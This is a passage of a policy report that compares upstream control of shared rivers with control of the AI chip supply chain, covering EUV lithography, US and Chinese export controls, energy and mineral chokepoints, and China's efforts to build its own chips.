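# Upstream Control of AI Chips and the Lessons of International River Treaties

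## What it means to be upstream

According to *Rivers* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026), some 276 rivers cross or follow an international border, and 2.8 billion people, about 40 percent of humanity, rely on them. Where such a river flows from one country into another, the upstream state can reduce or cut off the downstream state's water supply. The earliest treaty on record, from about 2500 BCE, dealt with tensions between two Sumerian cities over the Euphrates, and thousands of river agreements have followed.

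The AI supply chain has a similar shape. Training and running AI systems takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Only a handful of firms and states can make the most advanced chips, the machines that print them and some of the materials that go into them. The governments concerned can withhold these products, usually by refusing the export licence a seller needs to ship a controlled product abroad. Most other countries are downstream. River treaties are a long record of unequal neighbours settling how much water one lets through to the other, so anyone designing an international agreement on who may hold compute, and on what terms, may find them useful.

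### A simple river

The upper Rio Grande is a clear example of what it means to be upstream. It rises in the mountains of Colorado, runs south through New Mexico and meets Mexico at El Paso and Ciudad Juárez. In 1894 Mexico's envoy in Washington, Matías Romero, complained that American diversions had left the communities below Ciudad Juárez at risk of being "annihilated". The US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, replied in a legal opinion that a state is absolutely sovereign in its own territory, so the United States could use the river as it pleased. Criddle and Fox-Decent point out that Mexico was sovereign in its own territory too, and could argue by the same logic that the river must arrive undiminished. Neither doctrine can settle a dispute, because each gives the whole river to one side. The two governments bargained instead, and in a 1906 treaty the United States agreed to deliver a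 fixed volume of water every year while Mexico dropped its legal claims.

Diverting water, the cause of Romero's complaint, is the most obvious thing an upstream state can do. It can also store water behind a dam and choose when to release it. Irrigators lose their crop if the usual annual volume arrives after the growing season, and a sudden release causes a flood. India had both dangers in mind when it warned China against using a huge new dam on the Yarlung Tsangpo as a weapon. No treaty limits what China may do there, according to the legal forum Just Security. An upstream state can pollute the water, making it useless even if the full volume arrives. It can also withhold its river measurements, which a downstream state relies on for flood warnings. Under a 2014 plan, India has to pay China 850,000 yuan a year for these measurements, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's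 *Importance of transboundary river data sharing between India and China*.

Many upstream actions are easier to take than to reverse. Zeitoun and Warner, drawing on earlier work by Frey and Naff, argue in *Hydro-hegemony* (2006) that an upstream state can present its neighbour with a finished dam, and that getting the dam altered is far harder than building it was.

A downstream state cannot retaliate in kind on the same stretch of water, so it looks for other leverage over its upstream neighbour. Force is the least common form, though it has worked. Syria and Israel fought over water projects on the upper Jordan in 1951 and 1965, and both times the attacks stopped construction for good. Threats of a trade embargo, diplomatic isolation or military action may be the most common form, and a downstream state can also use trade to reward restraint. Some states ally with their neighbour's enemies,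 as Syria did until 1998 by backing Kurdish insurgents in Turkey.

Downstream states can also gain influence over a dam through its funding. A poor upstream state can seldom build a large dam without foreign lenders, and a downstream government with influential friends may be able to reach those lenders first. When Turkey sought finance for its Ilisu dam, environmental and Kurdish human-rights groups campaigned against the funding, and in 2001 Syria gained bargaining power it had perhaps not expected. Zeitoun and Warner class this as issue linkage, in which a concession on one matter is tied to a concession on another. A downstream state may also control a landlocked upstream state's route to the sea. Paraguay, for example, ships much of its trade down the Paraná through Argentina.

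A state can also be downstream in one place and upstream in another. Farther down, the Rio Grande is fed by tributaries from both the United States and Mexico. In a second treaty, signed in 1944, each country promised to supply a set volume from its own tributaries, so each has water it could withhold from the other.

### Position and power

The upstream state on a river is not always the most powerful one. Warner writes that "upstreamers use water to get more power, downstreamers use power to get more water". Turkey is both upstream and powerful on the Tigris and Euphrates, and has gone ahead with a chain of dams there on its own authority. Nepal is upstream of India but so much weaker that its plans for its own rivers have stalled. Egypt, the last country on the Nile before the sea, was for decades the strongest state on the river and could hold off upstream projects it disliked.

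Hydro-hegemony is Zeitoun and Warner's theory of how the stronger state shapes the arrangements on a shared river. They judge a state's strength in a river basin by its position on the river, its ability to build the works that exploit the water and, most importantly, its general power (economic, military, diplomatic). A strong state may capture the resource by building a dam or taking land, contain its neighbours by holding them to an arrangement that suits it, or integrate them by offering enough electricity, trade or other benefits that they prefer to go along. In their account, a strong state gets compliance most efficiently when the weaker side firmly believes that no other arrangement is thinkable, and least efficiently through open coercion.

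In the theory, treaties are one of the stronger side's tools. A treaty can fix an unequal division and give it legal standing, and if the stronger party then breaks the terms, the weaker one has nobody to enforce them. This is a problem for anyone who reads river treaties as models of cooperation. Zeitoun and Warner allow for a benign form of dominance, in which the strong state leads and the others gain. They think South Africa arguably came close to this on the Orange River, although they also report a complaint from Namibia of coercive tactics. Their main evidence comes from the Nile, the Jordan and the Tigris-Euphrates. They chose these basins because power there was clearly lopsided, so the paper is useful for understanding how strong states get their way but is a poor guide to how often weak states succeed.

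### Control of a hub

The second theory, weaponized interdependence, starts from networks instead of neighbours. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that networks of finance, communication and production tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a few nodes become hubs that the rest can hardly avoid. Businesses build these hubs for profit or efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through or to shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first use the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer could see everybody, and the second the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as a bargaining advantage that an actor draws from its position in a network.

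One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank shut out of it had few good alternatives. To exploit a hub like this, a government needs authority over it, as well as laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs it. As long as they agreed with one another, the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to monitor payments and to shut banks out. Farrell and Newman argue that on the internet, the United States had the domestic institutions it needed for surveillance but lacked those it would have needed to cut another country off.

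The theory probably doesn't cover a commodity that has many suppliers and needs no shared infrastructure, because a buyer refused by one seller can go to another. It applies to supply chains with a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, warns against calling every constraint a chokepoint. A general shortage of skilled workers can hold an industry back for years, but there is no single place where anyone could cut off the supply.

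Zeitoun and Warner argue that power matters more than position on the river, though position helps. Farrell and Newman treat position in the network as itself a source of power, which can give a state more leverage than its market share would suggest.

### The same position in the AI supply chain

Chips show that kind of leverage. *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Beaumier and Cartwright, 2024) explains that the United States accounted for only 13 percent of world trade in assembled semiconductors in 2019, yet its dominance of chip design allowed it to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips that China could not make itself. ICLE, a research centre, notes in its account of US export controls that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.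 Data centres already use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and a fuel supplier can reduce the flow much as a dam operator can. Russia, once the source of about 40 percent of the European Union's gas imports, sharply cut deliveries after invading Ukraine.

A state in the chip supply chain can also be downstream at one stage and upstream at another. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China responded by restricting sales of key minerals. The IMF (2025) treats this exchange as part of a wider contest for resources.

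Writers on AI governance chose compute as the thing to control for practical reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sums up the argument that advanced training needs many chips, and that chips in large numbers are detectable, easy to count and made by a concentrated industry. The same paper concedes that countries could eventually escape the control by building their own chip industries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the case earlier, gave another reason to expect the control to weaken. As hardware and software improve, any given level of AI capability costs less to reach, so a limit on chips restrains less.

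The upstream governments also haven't settled what they want from their position. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US technology controls as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. Under the transactional approach, the US could trade access to chips for concessions. Robust enforcement aims to deny China the chips, which leaves much less to negotiate about.

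No published work appears to compare the AI chip supply chain with shared rivers at length. Proposals for international control of compute draw more readily on nuclear arms control. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) models one institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency and another on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and uses the CERN physics laboratory and the F-35 fighter programme as models for joint development. None of the international proposals named in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is modelled on a river treaty. Russell and McGravey's *Digital oil* (2025) comes closer, arguing that oil is a more useful comparison for AI than nuclear technology.

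Other work applies theories of structural power directly to chips. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* treats compute as almost a textbook case of both the panopticon and the chokepoint effect, and *The Logistics of Hegemony* (2026) interprets the struggle over semiconductors as an adaptation of existing American dominance. These accounts are about how states gain and use control. River treaties add detailed terms on which upstream states have agreed to keep supplying the states that depend on them. The physical likeness is much looser, since a determined state may eventually be able to copy a chip factory but not a river.

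### What counts as a stable agreement

In this report, such terms work if the agreement is stable, meaning that the parties keep carrying it out without armed conflict and repair it after a shock. Whether a treaty survives is easier to count but much less informative. A treaty can stay in force while one side ignores it, or because the weaker side has no alternative. A treaty can also end without failing, if the parties replace it with a better one.

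Counting signed treaties has the same weakness. One scale that Zeitoun and Warner reproduce grades events between river states from minus 7, a formal declaration of war, to plus 7, the voluntary union of two states, and it places an international freshwater treaty at plus 6. The water terms that Israel and the Palestinians agreed in 1995 would rank as close cooperation on such a scale. Yet a decade later, by Zeitoun and Warner's figures, Israel controlled 90 percent of the shared water and the Palestinians 10 percent. The scholar Jan Selby had by then described their joint water committee as a tool more of domination than of cooperation. The absence of war proves little in such a case, since a weak state may keep the peace simply because it would lose a war. Stability as defined here does not measure fairness either, because a lopsided agreement counts as stable if both sides carry it out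 and repair it when it breaks.

The Rio Grande shows why performance and repair each need monitoring. In September 2020, Mexico owed the United States over 300,000 acre-feet of water under their 1944 treaty, almost a year's worth of deliveries (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). When the Mexican government announced that it would meet the debt, thousands of pecan farmers seized a dam in northern Mexico and closed its valves to save the water for their orchards. The National Guard retook the dam by force and the water flowed again, but a protester, Yesica Silva, died in the clashes. The two states had not fought, and Mexico had enforced the treaty against its own citizens, so on that occasion the agreement held in the full sense. Criddle and Fox-Decent call the river a success story for international cooperation, but note that Mexico has since fallen further behind.

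## Control of chips, lithography and energy

Making and running an AI chip depends on suppliers in at least six countries. Companies refine the minerals, design the circuits with specialised software, print them on silicon, add memory, package the parts and install the result in a data centre with enough electricity to run it. At several of these stages, one country, and sometimes one company, supplies nearly everyone. The table gives approximate shares for 2024 and 2025. The last column gives a rough judgement of how soon a determined buyer could get most of its supply elsewhere, based on how long comparable projects have taken.

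| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium | China | 99 percent | 2 to 4 years |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China | 90 percent | 5 to 10 years |
| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | 75 percent | 5 to 10 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent | 10 years or more |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90 percent | 5 years or more |
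| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80 percent | 3 to 6 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most AI chips | 2 to 3 years |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | Two-thirds or more | 5 years or more |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | 75 percent | Several years |

### From minerals to a finished chip

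A processor is mostly silicon, one of the most common elements in the earth's crust. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the polished wafers chipmakers start with. The scarcer minerals mostly go into the equipment around the processor. Engineers use gallium in efficient power converters, germanium in optical fibre, and rare earths in the magnets of hard drives, cooling fans and the motors inside chipmaking machines.

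Designers use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. In May 2025 the US government told these companies to stop selling to China without a licence, but it lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. A customer that already has the software can keep working for a while, but it needs updates for each new generation of manufacturing, so a long cutoff does much more damage than a short one.

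Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but has no chip factories of its own and relies mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Moving production can take years, even for a company that already knows how to make the chips. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. A newcomer would also have to learn how to make the chips, and even Samsung and Intel, with decades of experience and their own EUV machines, have struggled for years to match TSMC.

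High-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps fast processors from having to wait for data by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in large volumes. The US has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, including HBM made in South Korea.

The processor and its memory then go into a single package with very dense wiring. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips, and the first chips made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production for much of 2023 and 2024, but TSMC expanded capacity quickly, so it is probably the easiest chipmaking stage to replicate. It still depends on less visible suppliers, such as Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that makes nearly all the insulating film used in the base of high-performance chip packages.

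### Why EUV machines are the narrowest point

ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024. Each machine makes its light by firing 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hitting each one with a laser, first to flatten it and then to turn it into plasma. The plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors well enough.

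Unlike most of the other stages, EUV lacks even a second-best supplier, because the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. The other chipmaking stages also depend on EUV, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel use for their best processors and all three HBM makers use for memory.

Copying ASML's EUV lithography machine would take a long time. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for mass production only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

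China has a partial substitute in deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation of lithography. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about fourteen times longer than that of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but a chipmaker can expose the same layer several times to get a finer pattern. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used this method to make an advanced processor for Huawei in 2023. Each extra exposure adds cost and ruins more chips, but the method works well enough that some American lawmakers want to restrict DUV machines too.

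### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

The Dutch government decides what ASML may export, but American export rules also apply to some goods made abroad. Under one test, the rules generally cover a foreign product bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. For certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, the US has lowered the threshold to zero, unless the exporting country has its own control on the machine. ASML makes EUV light sources in San Diego at Cymer, which it bought in 2013, so its machines contain American parts.

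Another test, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. The version for advanced chips appears in the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under this version, US rules apply to a foreign-made item if it is a covered product going to a covered destination. The US adopted a similar rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024 but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

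Since October 2022, US law has also required US citizens and permanent residents to have a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers there.

But Washington has mostly relied on persuading the Dutch government. In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. It began requiring licences for the better DUV machines in 2023 and added some older models in 2024.

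The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict the sale of DUV machines to China and the servicing of those already there. As introduced in April 2026, it would give allied governments a limited time to adopt matching controls, after which the US would apply its own to their companies. The Dutch government rejected it in November 2026. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost.

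The servicing provision may matter more than the ban on sales. A ban on new machines leaves China with the hundreds it already owns, but their output would gradually fall without spare parts, software and regular maintenance by ASML's engineers.

The US and the Netherlands each hold part of the authority over ASML that Farrell and Newman think a government needs over a hub. The US has legal claims on the parts in ASML's machines and on some of the company's staff, while the Dutch government issues the licences. A lithography agreement between only Washington and Beijing would therefore leave out the Dutch government, which has the most direct control.

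### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A customer can use computing power in another country without any chip or machine crossing a border. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them abroad. BIS's own guidance had allowed this. In 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not count using software on a distant server as an export, as long as the customer received no code or controlled technology.

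Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that BIS guidance from May 2026 required a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence, but a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

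The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's writers. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this happen before.

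The rule places a condition on the chips themselves and does not turn renting them into an export. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve those companies. This is much broader than the description in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which gives the target as data centres in the embargoed countries.

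Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a large amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each. Companies train their largest models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips, so the threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training.

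An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings, because data centres that share a workload over a network are counted together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might also rent a smaller amount of compute from each of many unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train a large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it might work well enough for running existing models.

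The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the new use requires a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

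A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will be diverted to a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. The requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US, provided the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

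These countries are downstream of the US for chips, and the rule puts pressure on their governments as well as their companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the US may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. The threat of import restrictions is a form of issue linkage, which river states also use, because it ties a country's access to the American market to how it polices chips.

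Besides renting advanced chips, a Chinese company can design its own and have a foreign factory make them. Chipmakers and packagers already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country where buyers need a licence for such chips.

The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip exports. The US never enforced that rule, and industry and allied governments had protested against it. The new rule drops the tiers but keeps the legal power behind them, which is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

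It is too early to know how well any of this will work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to rely on sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. Meanwhile, American policy on direct sales has been loosening. In January, the US began to consider some sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to a numerical cap and a charge, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy some chips at home but find it harder to rent similar ones abroad.

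### Electricity, gas and helium

Chips that have cleared every export control still need electricity. Wood's distinction between a shortage and a chokepoint is useful here.

The main problem with transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the data centre, is a shortage. A large one can take two to four years to arrive. The US imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, but from many countries, so no single government could cut off the supply.

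Gas turbines are closer to a chokepoint. Many developers have decided to generate their own power rather than wait for the grid, and three companies make most of the large turbines. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova had almost none left to sell for delivery before 2029. The manufacturers can't expand quickly because the blades in the hottest part of a turbine come from a few specialised foundries that also supply jet engines. All three companies are in the US or allied countries, whose governments could restrict exports together. Developers could instead use smaller gas engines, solar power with batteries, or fuel cells, though these may cost more or take up more land.

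A grid connection is the one input that the host country always controls. In northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility warned in 2024 that a large new connection could take up to seven years. Developers had hoped for federal help, but *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reported in late November that they faced a more fragmented set of rules than ever. The Senate has passed a bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, with provisions on connecting data centres to the grid. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) discusses the bill. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US, so power is probably a tighter constraint on the US, which controls the chips, than on China, which the US is trying to restrain.

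Chip factories need a lot of power too, and the most important ones are in places with little fuel of their own. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and now gets about half its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Taiwan's storage tanks hold only about eleven days' supply. South Korea gets more than a quarter of its electricity from gas and imports nearly all of it.

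Before 2026, Taiwan bought around 30 percent of its LNG from Qatar. South Korea bought less Qatari gas but relied on Qatar for about 65 percent of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers during production and to check equipment for leaks. Producers separate helium from natural gas, so a halt in gas production also stops helium production. Chipmakers can recycle some helium but can't stockpile much, because the liquid boils off within weeks.

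The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 disrupted both supplies. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's only sea route to its customers, nearly stopped. In early March, QatarEnergy, the state gas company, stopped LNG production after Iranian drone attacks on its plants. The company's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, told Reuters that missile strikes later that month had put 17 percent of Qatar's LNG export capacity out of action for three to five years, and that helium exports would fall by 14 percent.

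Iran makes neither advanced chips nor the helium that South Korea buys. Its leverage came from the shipping route, much as Argentina's leverage over landlocked Paraguay comes from the lower Paraná. A compute agreement between chip producers and their customers could therefore fail because of a state that has no part in the chip industry. The producers might reduce the risk by buying gas from more countries and storing more of it, but this would take years and a lot of money.

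### China's control of minerals

China is upstream of the US for minerals. In 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets, refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. The ores are fairly common. China's advantage is in refining, which is dirty, technically difficult and not very profitable.

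Gallium and germanium are by-products. Refiners extract gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and get most germanium from zinc ore or coal ash. China makes nearly all the world's new gallium and about 60 percent of its refined germanium. World production of gallium is less than a thousand tonnes a year, so a few new plants could replace much of China's output. But the small size of the market also discourages companies from building them, since China could lower its prices and put a new competitor out of business.

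China has used this position mainly in response to American chip controls. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the US, a day after Washington announced new restrictions on HBM and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for several days.

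That October, China announced a rule much like the American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, and products that went into advanced chips would face special scrutiny. China suspended the rule a month later under a temporary truce. The US also suspended a rule that extended its sanctions to companies owned by listed firms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues that suspension through 10 January 2027.

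China has had trouble with diversion too. Its December 2024 ban also covered antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico then rose sharply, which suggests that traders were sending Chinese metal through those countries. Thailand is now also one of the five countries that Washington suspects of letting chips through to China.

A mineral cutoff takes effect faster than a chip cutoff but probably weakens sooner. Car factories stopped within weeks of losing their magnets, while a country without EUV machines falls behind over several years. But buyers of rare earths have found other suppliers. After China restricted shipments to Japan in 2010, the Japanese government helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas, and over the next decade or so Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about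 60 percent.

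## How an AI supply chain differs from a river

When China restricted rare earths, Japan could turn to an Australian mine, but Egypt has no alternative to the Nile. Much of a river treaty depends on physical facts such as the lack of another source, and the AI supply chain differs from a river in at least six of these facts.

### Substitution

River water has only partial substitutes. Israel gets most of its drinking water from the sea, but desalinated water is too expensive for most crops, and crops use most of the water drawn from most shared rivers. By contrast, a state that cannot buy chips can build its own chip industry, and China is trying to replace almost every stage of the supply chain at once.

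In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had started mass production of immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machines still need testing and rely on Japanese parts. Delays at the suppliers limit output in 2026, so for now the machines partly replace dependence on the Netherlands with dependence on Japan.

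EUV is much further off. The Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source in October (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's production machines have about 600 watts. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found experts doubtful that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought China might be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the US and its allies to lift their restrictions. Negotiators should probably discount such announcements.

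SMIC meanwhile keeps improving what it can make with repeated DUV exposures. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that its newest process packs transistors as densely as one that TSMC introduced in 2020. But many of the chips don't work. Morgan Stanley forecast a yield of 30 percent for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

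Epoch AI, a research institute with the most detailed estimates of output, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. About a third of Huawei's chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies stockpiled before the US restricted it or smuggled in afterwards. Half use slower memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it would reach 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

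These forecasts could be somewhat low. Huawei has brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of HBM, has more money to expand. Its third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, partly because memory prices had risen, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the same newspaper. But a new design doesn't help much if factories can't make enough of the chips. Epoch AI sees memory as the main limit, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to SMIC's shortage of advanced production lines.

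### Whether export controls speed up substitution

In *Chips, China and Choke Points* (2025), Steinfeld argued that American controls give Chinese companies and officials a stronger motive to invest in their own technology. Huawei is the usual example. The US began cutting it off in 2019, and only four years later SMIC was making Huawei's advanced processor.

Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts more weight on how often the US changed its mind. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits and sold hundreds of thousands of them in China. The US banned the chip in April 2025 and said in July that it would license it again, but Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy it. In this account, Beijing concluded that it could not rely on any American chip for long.

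Controls also send customers to Chinese manufacturers. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes Chinese demand for AI chips as a captive market for the company. Epoch AI sees a similar effect on Huawei's software, because the more Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, the more faults they will find and help to fix. The software is years behind Nvidia's, and the AI company DeepSeek gave up on training a model with Huawei chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

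The counterargument is that China already wanted to make its own chips, and that the controls deprive it of the means to do so. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before the main restrictions. Brookings compares China's chip policy with its treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. No American embargo prompted that policy, which suggests that China might have favoured its own chips even without the controls.

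The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued for keeping the controls, using assumptions generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make about 800,000 in 2025, as the paper assumed, although Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts to do so.

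The two sides may be right about different products. A ban on finished chips creates demand for Chinese ones, which probably speeds up substitution. A ban on chipmaking machines slows it. Chinese chipmakers bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. For lithography, the figure was only 18 percent, mostly for packaging and older chips. Nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without controls. The most likely reading is that the controls have made China try harder but have so far held back its output.

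Loosening the controls may no longer change China's course. The US approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, partly to keep them dependent on American technology, according to Brookings. China let in only a few of the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them. A treaty that promises chips would need a rule for when the buyer's government refuses them. River treaties can mostly ignore refusal, because a downstream state hardly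 ever refuses water except in a flood.

Substitution makes a lasting agreement harder, because a state that expects to have its own supply in ten years will concede less for imports today. But China's progress is slow, so access to foreign chips and machines will probably still be worth bargaining over into the early 2030s.

### Stock and flow

A farmer who gets no water in the growing season loses that year's crop, but a data centre that gets no new chips keeps using the ones it has. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and some chips run for longer. An upstream state can slow the growth of another country's compute but can't take back chips already sold.

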